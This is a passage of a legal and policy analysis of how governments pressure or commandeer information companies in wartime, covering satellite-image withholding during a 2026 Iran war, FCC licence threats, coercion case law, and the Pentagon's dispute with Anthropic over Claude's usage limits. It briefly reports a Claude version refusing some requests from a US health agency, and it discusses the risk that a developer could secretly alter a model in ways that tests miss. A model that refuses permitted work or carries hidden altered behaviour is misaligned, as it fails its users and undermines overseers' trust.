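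Alerts must also be rare to be effective. Dryer records that soon after Pearl Harbor, the American broadcasters' association told stations not to use sound effects that listeners might mistake for air-raid alarms, and to keep phrases such as "Attention all men!" for important war purposes. By 1944 the association admitted that broadcasters wondered whether war messages were nearing the saturation point. If a government used the alert banner for casualty figures and war bonds, users would learn to close it without reading it.

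The argument for compulsion is weaker when people have time to check the message. Nobody has to act on a casualty figure immediately, the ministry has an interest in a low one, and outsiders can count graves. Making a company display the official number under the ministry's name does fairly little harm, but the reasoning behind air-raid alerts does not justify it, and it does not support hiding the outsiders' count either. The Christmas appeal is a harder case. The shortage of seats was real and the government wanted people to act, but the campaign ran for two weeks, which left plenty of time to disclose that the government was behind it.

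Even a genuine alert justifies requiring a company only to display it, not to make the model give the alert as its own answer. Officials can be wrong, or may want civilians to stay at home so that troops can use the roads. Suppose an evacuation order sends people over a bridge that then collapses. A chatbot that shows the order in a banner can also show a local reporter's account that the bridge is down. If the model has to give the official route as its own answer, it will keep sending people to the bridge until the ministry changes the notice.

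## Government requests and threats without a legal order

A government can sometimes get a company to withhold information just by asking. During the 2026 war with Iran, the United States asked satellite companies to stop supplying pictures of the Middle East, and one withheld its pictures for about three months. Early in the same war, the head of the US broadcasting regulator warned television stations that they could lose their licences over their news coverage. Neither was a legal order. Demand D, the unwritten request that a chatbot company "be careful" about criticism of the war, would work the same way.

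### Satellite images of the Iran war

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, runs more than 200 satellites that photograph most of the Earth's land every day. In the days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, reporters used satellite pictures to check official accounts and sometimes to report events before officials did. Before the Pentagon released details, CNN showed the wrecked operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). Other outlets concluded that an American missile had probably hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing about 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from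 the Iran War* (2026).

Planet then cut back access in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Access to Planet's images |
|---|---|
| 6 March | 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq, Kuwait and nearby conflict zones |
| 10–11 March | Delay extended to 14 days and widened to all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Images withheld indefinitely, back to 9 March, at the US government's request |
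| Early July | About 250,000 images taken from 9 March onward restored |
| November | Access to the Middle East partly restored, according to press reports |

Reports differ by a day on two of these dates. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) dates the announcement of the 14-day delay to 10 March, while CJR dates the notice to customers to 11 March. The withheld period starts on 9 March according to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026), and on 8 March according to CJR.

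The April decision was also retroactive. Under the announced 14-day delay, customers could already have seen pictures taken up to about 21 March, but Planet was now withholding everything taken since 9 March.

The restored pictures covered damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). A defence analyst told the BBC that the damage matched American and Israeli accounts of the campaign, so for months Planet had also been withholding evidence that supported the government's account.

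In November some reports made it sound as though the government had imposed a new restriction. Their source was an opinion video that the New York Times published on 11 November, in which the researcher Ollie Ballinger described a blackout lasting much of the year. The next day, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) described "new pressures". On 29 November the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi repeated the story in *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Neither report gives a date for a new request, and Militarnyi adds that Planet had partly restored access by the time the Times piece was ready. In October the satellite image reseller Apollo Mapping had told customers, in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, that the zones it could not supply had shrunk significantly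 in recent weeks. The evidence therefore suggests that the limits eased slowly after July, without a second cut-off.

### The targeting argument

The government was concerned that Iran could use commercial satellite pictures to target American troops. Planet told customers that the request was for "safety and operational security reasons", according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026). The concern is serious because a fresh picture can reveal where aircraft are parked, and a picture taken after an attack can help the attacker decide whether to strike again.

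The evidence that Iran needed Planet's pictures is weak. CJR found no sign that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Iran has satellite pictures of its own, and in May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying it with more. Militarnyi reports that Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places once American companies withdrew.

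The length of the restriction is also hard to explain. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay solved the targeting problem and that he was not sure an indefinite delay did. He guessed that officials were embarrassed by what the pictures had revealed. The government could reply that even an old picture can help an enemy pick out a building, since bases don't move, but that argument would justify withholding pictures of any base forever.

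The restrictions hurt journalists most in the first one to three days after a strike, when governments are still disputing what happened. Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat told the journalism site Storybench that without recent images his team had to qualify its findings more carefully. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where researchers used high-resolution images to identify destroyed buildings and the weapons that had hit them.

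Some reporters worked around the American cut-off of satellite images by using pictures that Iran had released of its own strikes. The Washington Post checked these against older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones. It counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 damaged or destroyed pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the public record showed.

### Why a request was enough

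A Planet spokesperson said that no government had directed the company's March delays, although it had consulted experts inside and outside government, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April, Planet told customers that the government had asked all providers to withhold images "voluntarily". Its rival Vantor, formerly Maxar, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying a long-standing policy.

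American satellite operators have needed a federal licence since 1992, and the licensing system gives the government a formal power, "shutter control", to order a company to withhold images for national security. Under the rules that CustomsMobile reproduces, the commerce secretary can issue such an order to some classes of operator, but only temporarily and only after the secretary of defense or the secretary of state makes a determination. CJR reports that the government has never formally used the power, and that under a 2020 revision, restrictions were to be confined to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". An indefinite cut-off across an entire region would be hard to fit within those limits, but they don't apply to an informal request.

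In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon restricted access to high-resolution satellite images of the country without a legal order. It bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could take them.

Money probably mattered in 2026 too. Defence and intelligence contracts brought in nearly 60% of Planet's revenue in the quarter before the April cut-off, according to Michigan Public's *How governments have tried to hide information about the Iran war online* (2026), which carries an NPR report. Ballinger says any pressure from the US government "carries a lot of weight" because the government is these companies' biggest customer. No public evidence shows that an official mentioned contracts to Planet, and the company may simply have agreed that its pictures put soldiers at risk.

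### The FCC and ABC

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses local television and radio stations, which must serve the public interest in return for using the airwaves. It does not license national networks, cable channels or newspapers. On 14 March its chairman, Brendan Carr, reposted a complaint by President Trump about coverage of the strikes on Iran. Carr added that broadcasters running "hoaxes and news distortions" had "a chance now to correct course before their license renewals come up" (Mijares Torres, 2026, *FCC's Carr threatens TV broadcast licenses over news coverage*).

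No station's licence was due for renewal until 2028. The commission's only Democrat, Anna Gomez, said the threat would not survive in court but that its chilling effect was real.

The dispute with the network ABC then moved away from the war. On 28 April the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for licence renewal at least two years early, citing investigations into possible discrimination in the company's diversity programmes. The order came one day after Trump had called for ABC to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over a joke about the president's wife, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026).

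On 16 July ABC chose not to broadcast a presidential address live. Trump used the speech, which was not a wartime announcement, to repeat his claim that the 2018 and 2020 elections had been rigged. He said that ABC and NBC, which had also declined to show it, should lose their licences. Six days later Carr said the FCC would consider ABC's decision in its review. American law does not generally require stations to carry such a speech, whereas the British government has the power to order an announcement. But a station facing a licence review might well decide to carry the next one.

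ABC and its owner, Disney, sued in August. On 25 November, federal judge Loren AliKhan issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the early reviews while the case continues. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation for protected speech and wrote, "This is not a close case" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). The test was whether the reviews would "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" (Inquisitr, 2026, *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses*), so a company's decision to sue does not defeat its claim.

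The FCC called the ruling wrong and expects to win. The judge ruled on the licence reviews, not on Carr's post about war coverage, so the decision does not settle what an official may say to broadcasters in wartime. It also came more than eight months after the post, too late to help any station that softened its reporting in March, during the weeks of heaviest fighting.

Some companies had given way to Carr before. In September 2025, he suggested that stations were risking their licences by showing Kimmel's programme. Two large owners of local stations then dropped it, and both restored it later that month. In February 2026, the CBS host Stephen Colbert said his network had stopped him from broadcasting an interview with a Senate candidate because it feared Carr's reaction. Colbert put the interview on YouTube, where it drew more than nine million views.

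### Persuasion and coercion

American constitutional law lets officials criticise a publisher, argue with it and ask it to change what it publishes, but not coerce it into suppressing speech. The difference matters because a coerced publisher is carrying out the government's decision rather than its own. Three Supreme Court cases define the boundary between persuasion and coercion.

In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and gave the lists to the police. One distributor withdrew the books, and a police officer visited him to ask what he had done about the lists. The commission had no power to ban books and argued that it was only giving advice, but the Supreme Court looked at how the scheme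 worked in practice and held that it was unconstitutional censorship.

National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated banks and insurers in New York. The gun-rights group alleged that she had urged them to cut ties with it, and had told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. A unanimous Court ruled that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It drew on four questions that lower courts had used:

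- What were the official's words and tone?
- Did the official have regulatory power over the company?
- Did the company take the message as a threat?
- Did the official mention harmful consequences?

No single factor decides whether a government request amounts to a threat. An official with great power may still make a polite request, and a threat can be clear even if the official never states the consequences of refusing.

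Murthy v. Missouri (2024) is the most relevant of the three cases to online services, but it did not change the line between persuasion and coercion. Two states and five social media users argued that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had not shown that particular officials had caused particular platforms to restrict their posts, or were likely to do so again. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such material and had begun doing so before many of their contacts with officials. The Court also rejected the argument that users could sue just because they wanted to read what others had posted.

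These cases suggest why a news outlet would have struggled to challenge the Planet request. Planet's email to customers cites the government's request, which is better evidence of cause than the users in Murthy had. But Planet says it had already imposed a 14-day delay, so the government could argue that the company would have withheld the pictures anyway. Officials also made no known threat.

### Officials' demands about chatbot answers

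Officials have already put this kind of pressure on AI companies in peacetime. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He called the answer "objectively" wrong and threatened to investigate the company for misleading consumers, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*. No lawsuit followed. Representing Missouri in the Murthy litigation, Bailey had earlier argued that federal officials broke the law by pressing platforms to remove posts.

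A ranking of presidents is a political opinion, which a newspaper could print without risking a fraud case. FIRE says the letter no doubt put considerable pressure on OpenAI, but gives no evidence that it changed any answers. Other developers could still read the letter and train their models to avoid such rankings.

Senator Marsha Blackburn had more visible success. In *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots*, Mchangama, the founder of a free-speech research centre, describes a Senate hearing on false statements by AI models. Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented defamatory stories about Blackburn and a conservative activist. Blackburn told a Google executive to "shut it down", and the next day the company disabled consumer access to the model.

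Her complaint was stronger than Bailey's, since the model had made false factual claims about real people. But consumers also lost the model for every other purpose, which went well beyond what she had complained about. A newspaper would normally have corrected the article. Correcting one kind of answer in a model takes longer and may not work fully, so a company under pressure has a reason to remove much more than the official objected to. Anyone who had already downloaded Gemma's weights could keep using the model.

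Mchangama also criticises the Dutch data protection authority, which warned before a national election that chatbots were "unreliable and clearly biased" as a source of voting advice. A public warning to voters is closer to persuasion than to coercion, because voters can judge the regulator's evidence and the companies can answer it.

### "Be careful" as a legal question

The table applies the four questions from Vullo to three of the real messages and to demand D, assuming that D reaches an American company during a war. The assessments are inferences, since no court has ruled on any of the messages.

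| Message | Tone | Sender's power | Company's reaction | Consequence mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to Planet | Polite | Licences and contracts | Complied and called it voluntary | None known |
| Carr's post on war coverage | Threatening | Licences of local stations | ABC sued after later steps | Loss of licence |
| Bailey's letter to OpenAI | Accusing | Investigation and lawsuit | No confirmed change | Investigation |
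| Demand D | Polite and vague | Depends on the caller | Probably refuses more | None |

Carr's post and Bailey's letter look most like coercion. Demand D would probably count as persuasion if the caller were a press officer who objected to one answer and sent evidence. The same words would be harder to classify if they came from the official who manages the company's defence contract. If that official added that the contract was up for review in the spring, the call would start to resemble the conversation Vullo allegedly had with Lloyd's.

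Government pressure would also be hard to prove. The company is the only party that heard the call, and it may not want to sue the government if the government is its customer. A user who got a refusal would have to connect it to a particular official, which the users in Murthy failed to do, and the refusal could also reflect the company's own commercial reasons to avoid arguments about a war. Chatbot users would not know that a request existed, whereas Planet's customers got an email. The wartime American press code was public, so everyone could read what the government was asking for.

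Vagueness helps the government too. A request to "be careful" has no end date, and nobody can tell when a company has stopped following it. By contrast, outsiders can check whether a company is following a request to "withhold pictures taken since 9 March", and they could see when Planet lifted that restriction.

### What refusal costs a government contractor

A company might comply with demand D even if it thought the request improper, because refusing could cost it more than complying. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it earns $500 million a year from government contracts and believes refusing would raise the chance of losing them by ten percentage points. Its expected loss from refusing is $50 million a year. If it instead makes the chatbot a little more cautious about the war, it may lose a few subscribers, but most users will never notice. The company can make this calculation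 even if the official never mentions the contracts.

The government has many ordinary reasons for not renewing a contract, such as price or a change of plan, so a company that lost one would find it hard to prove it was being punished. The Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic has given other suppliers reason to think the risk of punishment is real. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts, which could give officials still more leverage.

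A large AI company with millions of paying customers may depend on the government much less than Planet does, and could afford to lose a contract. But it may also need export licences, permits for data centres or a favourable outcome in an antitrust case. The same government controls all of these decisions, and a company doesn't know which of them an official has in mind.

Vantor's case suggests that companies may sometimes restrict material without a government request. Vantor says nobody in government contacted it, yet it restricted pictures of the same war under its existing policy. It may have done so purely to protect troops. An AI company could likewise adopt a cautious rule about war before the government contacted it, leaving no official for a court to question.

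## Taking control of companies and networks

When a request is not enough, a government can take over a company or order it to supply something. Demand C is such an order, and would make the company give the military a version of its model without usage limits. The United States has taken over radio stations, telephone lines and steel mills during wars. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use a Korean War law to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its chatbot Claude, but instead shut the company out of military work.

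### Radio, telephones and telegraphs, 1917–1919

On 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson ordered the Navy to take over the radio stations it needed and close the others. The Radio Act of 1912 already allowed this in wartime, provided the government compensated the owners. The Navy absorbed more than fifty commercial stations, and thousands of amateurs had to stop transmitting. Radio then mostly carried messages between ships and the shore, so the takeover gave the Navy a communications system and kept spies from using radio. It also let the government address foreign audiences. In 1918 the Navy used a powerful New Jersey station built by the Marconi company to send Wilson's peace terms, the Fourteen Points, to Europe.

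The telephone and telegraph companies stayed independent until August 1918. Western Union had refused to let its operators join a union, and the union threatened to strike. Congress passed a resolution in July that let the president take over the lines for the rest of the war, and Wilson put Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge of them. Burleson left the companies' managers in place but set the rates, and he raised long-distance charges two months after the armistice.

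South Dakota tried to hold telephone companies to its own lower rates. In Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota (1919), the Supreme Court sided with the federal government. It would not consider whether the federal takeover of the lines had been necessary, because Congress had left that decision to the president. The companies got their lines back on 1 August 1919.

Burleson controlled both the wires and the post. He did not tell callers what to say, but he was already using the Espionage Act to keep antiwar magazines such as The Masses out of the mail.

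### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 makes these wartime powers permanent. The Brennan Center warned about this takeover power. Congress extended it from radio to wire communications in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor, and the radio and wire powers have different conditions.

| | Radio stations and some other transmitters | Wire communication |
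|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The president proclaims war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, or acts to preserve neutrality | The president proclaims a state of war or a threat of war |
| Powers | Suspend the rules, close stations, or put them under a government department | The same |
| Time limit | None fixed in advance | Six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress decides |
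| Payment | Just compensation | Just compensation |

The president makes the proclamation alone in both cases. A threat of war is enough to invoke either power, and a natural disaster is enough to invoke the power over radio. During the Second World War the government closed amateur stations again but left the broadcasting networks and telephone companies in private hands.

No court has decided whether section 706 covers AI services. It would clearly cover much of the network between the user and the chatbot, since mobile phone masts are radio stations and telephone lines and exchanges are wire facilities. The AI company's own servers are a harder case. The Communications Act defines wire communication as sending writing, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, together with the equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". The government could argue that this includes a data centre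 that receives questions and returns answers over cables. The company could reply that it writes the answers itself and that transmission is incidental to its service. The company has the better argument on the wording, but a court in wartime might be reluctant to rule against the president.

Even if the government won that argument, section 706 would be a crude way to control what a model says. Closing a network would cut off hospitals and banks along with the chatbot. Putting a data centre under a government department would give officials the building and machines, but they would still need people who knew how to change the model.

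### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared that a stoppage would cut off weapons and ammunition, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The company presidents were to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. Truman cited no specific statute for the order and relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief.

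The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills by six votes to three in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the seizure order had to rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and found support in neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and had rejected the idea. Two statutes let the government take property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and called the procedure in one of them too cumbersome for the crisis.

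Later courts have relied most on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power depended on what Congress had done. It is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Wilson's takeover of the telephones falls in the first category and Truman's seizure of the mills in the last.

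By inference, Youngstown would be an obstacle for a president who took over an AI company without authorization from Congress. If he instead ordered the company to supply the military, he would probably cite a statute, and the dispute would then be about what the statute covers.

### The Defense Production Act

The US government would most likely use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to control AI companies. Truman's lawyers had found its seizure procedure too cumbersome, and Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The remaining powers let the government direct what companies make and whom they serve first. It can use these powers for purposes connected with national defence even without a war or declared emergency, so the Act is broader than an emergency power in the strict sense.

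The most used power in the Defense Production Act is the priority order, also called a rated order. The government attaches a rating to a contract, and the company must accept the contract and fill it before any unrated work. A company that delivers late to another customer as a result is not liable for damages. Companies may normally turn down an order for something they don't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet their regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions.

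The allocation power goes further, letting the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. It has barely been used since, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). To control the general civilian market for a material, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

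A company that wilfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible faces up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its executives have reason to take the threat of prison seriously.

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done many times. The extension in force when Rozenshtein wrote ran through September 2026, so an order issued after that would need a later renewal. Congress has sometimes renewed the Act late. Most of it was out of force from October 1990 to August 1991, including the whole Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush relied on older wartime statutes to give defence orders priority.

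The government applied the Act to AI before 2026. President Biden used its information-gathering powers in an order, since rescinded, that required developers to report on training and safety tests. Republicans called that overreach. The order required companies to provide information, whereas a priority or allocation order controls what they supply.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

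American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 they used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon accepted these terms, gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

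In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of military work. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The two threats conflicted, because the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as essential.

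Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful. This was the closest the government came to commandeering. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the government never had to compel Anthropic to help.

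Hegseth signed the formal determination afterwards, on 3 March, when the United States was already at war with Iran. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Each side's reasons

The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier adding its own limits to those the law already places on the armed forces. Its spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Accepting the two limits would therefore not have ruled out anything the Pentagon said it planned to do, but it would have let a company write rules for military operations.

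The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could telephone for an exception when it needed one. An officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike having to call. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) makes the most moderate version of the government's case. It argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but creates uncertainty if it sells a vital tool and keeps control over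 lawful military uses.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It said Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people from them. It also said that it had never objected to any particular military operation.

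The reliability argument is technical. Tests could support or undermine it, and it could stop being true as models improve. The surveillance argument is about gaps in the law, which Congress could close. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should have set rules for both uses, which would have left the Pentagon and the company much less to fight over.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the company therefore had to sue in both a federal trial court in California and the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage military purchases of AI "during an active military conflict",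 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | California trial court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on military national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
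| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of notice beforehand | Unlawful | Any error was harmless |
| Outcome | Designation, government-wide ban and contractor boycott struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The differences between the statutes explain part of the split. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The majority thought the company's good intentions were irrelevant under the broader one.

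The courts also viewed the technical facts differently. The Pentagon first suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government did not contradict this evidence, and argued instead that a future version might arrive with hidden changes. Lin took the change of argument as a sign of pretext. The D.C. Circuit majority found the new argument sufficient, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one in training.

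The timing of the designation says little about its motive, because Amodei refused the contract term and criticised it publicly in the same statement. Lin had stronger evidence. No one had recorded a supply-chain concern in the two years the limits had been in place, and Michael complained in his memorandum justifying the designation that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's best reply is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, but the Pentagon acted only after the company rejected the contract term.

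Anthropic also relied on Youngstown in California, arguing that Trump had no authority to order every agency to drop the company. It lost that claim because it had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his powers. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier. Youngstown gives much less help to a supplier that the government stops paying than to an owner whose mills the president seizes.

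In her dissent in Washington, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In its petition for a rehearing by the full court, filed on 13 October, Anthropic similarly argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. Until it rules, the September decision stands.

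Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so neither court decided whether it could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms. Lin mentioned Hegseth's threat to use the Act only as evidence that he did not really regard the company as a danger.

### Three orders the government could have given

The day after Hegseth made the threat, Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued that its legality depends on exactly what the government orders.

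A priority order could put the Pentagon ahead of Anthropic's other customers for the same model on the same terms. The government routinely issues such orders, including for software, and Rozenshtein regards the power as well established. A priority order would not have helped Hegseth, because he already had the model and objected to the terms.

If the government demanded the existing model without the contractual limits, the parties would disagree about what the product is. The government would say that Claude has the same weights and abilities whatever the contract forbids, so it wants an existing product on different terms. Anthropic would say that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Claude without the limits would then be a new product, and Congress never clearly let the president force companies to make new products. The rule that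 lets a company refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms also helps Anthropic, unless the Commerce Department overrides it. Rozenshtein finds neither side's case decisive but thinks the broad allocation power, with its reference to "conditions", somewhat favors the government.

The court record has since shown that Anthropic could not technically enforce the two limits or see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. This gives the government another argument, because deleting the limits from the contract would not have changed the software. But it also weakens the argument that the limits threatened to stop an operation.

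The government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude until it no longer refused certain tasks. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, but courts are wary when officials claim vast powers based on unclear wording. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The comparison is limited because the FBI was relying on a much weaker statute. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled free-speech question of whether a developer's training choices are its own expression.

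Because the Act's criminal penalties make open defiance risky, a company would probably obey under protest and ask a court for a temporary order within days. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed what companies did. Other large AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by then, and xAI had also agreed to them for classified work.

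### Applying this to demand C

Demand C, for "a version without usage limits", could mean several different orders, because a company can place its limits in different layers. The assessments in this table are inferences from Rozenshtein's analysis.

| Where the limit is | What the company would have to do | Legal difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The contract or usage policy | Sell the same model on new terms | Contested, with a slight advantage to the government |
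| The system prompt and filters | Change the software around the model | Higher, since somebody has to build a new configuration |
| The weights | Train the model again | Highest |

A well-advised government would start at the top of the table. If soldiers still got refusals after the contract changed, officials would know that the remaining limits were in the software, and the company might be willing to help. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this without being ordered to.

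If the company was unwilling, the government might demand a copy of the weights and retrain the model itself. The weights already exist, so this avoids the objection to ordering a new product. But a company that sells only access to its model has never sold the weights, and it would have to give up its most valuable asset. It could argue that this is a seizure, which the Defense Production Act has not allowed since 1953.

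Forced retraining also has a practical weakness. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, and it would have more reason to fear this from a company it had forced to build one. The military could test the model, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. Failures were easier to detect in 1918, when Burleson could leave the telephone managers in place because anyone could hear whether a call had gone through.

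### The withdrawal order of June 2026

A government can also stop a company from supplying its product. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

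The episode resembles the closing of radio stations in 1917, but the legal basis was quite different. Export controls limit what companies may send to foreigners, and the statute behind them, in force since 2018, requires no war or declared emergency. An export rule can take a product off the market at home, possibly because American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. An online company that cannot reliably tell which of its users are foreign may have to stop serving everyone.

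An executive order issued the same month asked AI companies to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order called this voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The June withdrawal makes that description plausible, because a company that has had to withdraw two models has a strong reason to ask the government before releasing another.

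A wartime government could use such a power to shut down a chatbot whose answers it disliked, without having to identify a single objectionable sentence. But users would notice the shutdown at once, whereas they might not notice changed answers, and they would lose the chatbot's help with everything else. A shutdown would also do little to stop the use of open-weight models already in circulation.

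### Military supply and public answers

The disputes of 2026 were about what the military could do with a model and whether customers could get one. If Hegseth had won everything he asked for, the Pentagon would have had a less restricted Claude Gov, but the public version would have given civilians the same answers about the war with Iran. Burleson controlled telephone prices but not what people said on their calls. The closest historical case is the private New Jersey radio station that the government took over and used to send its own message, but that message was meant for Europe and was identified as the president's.

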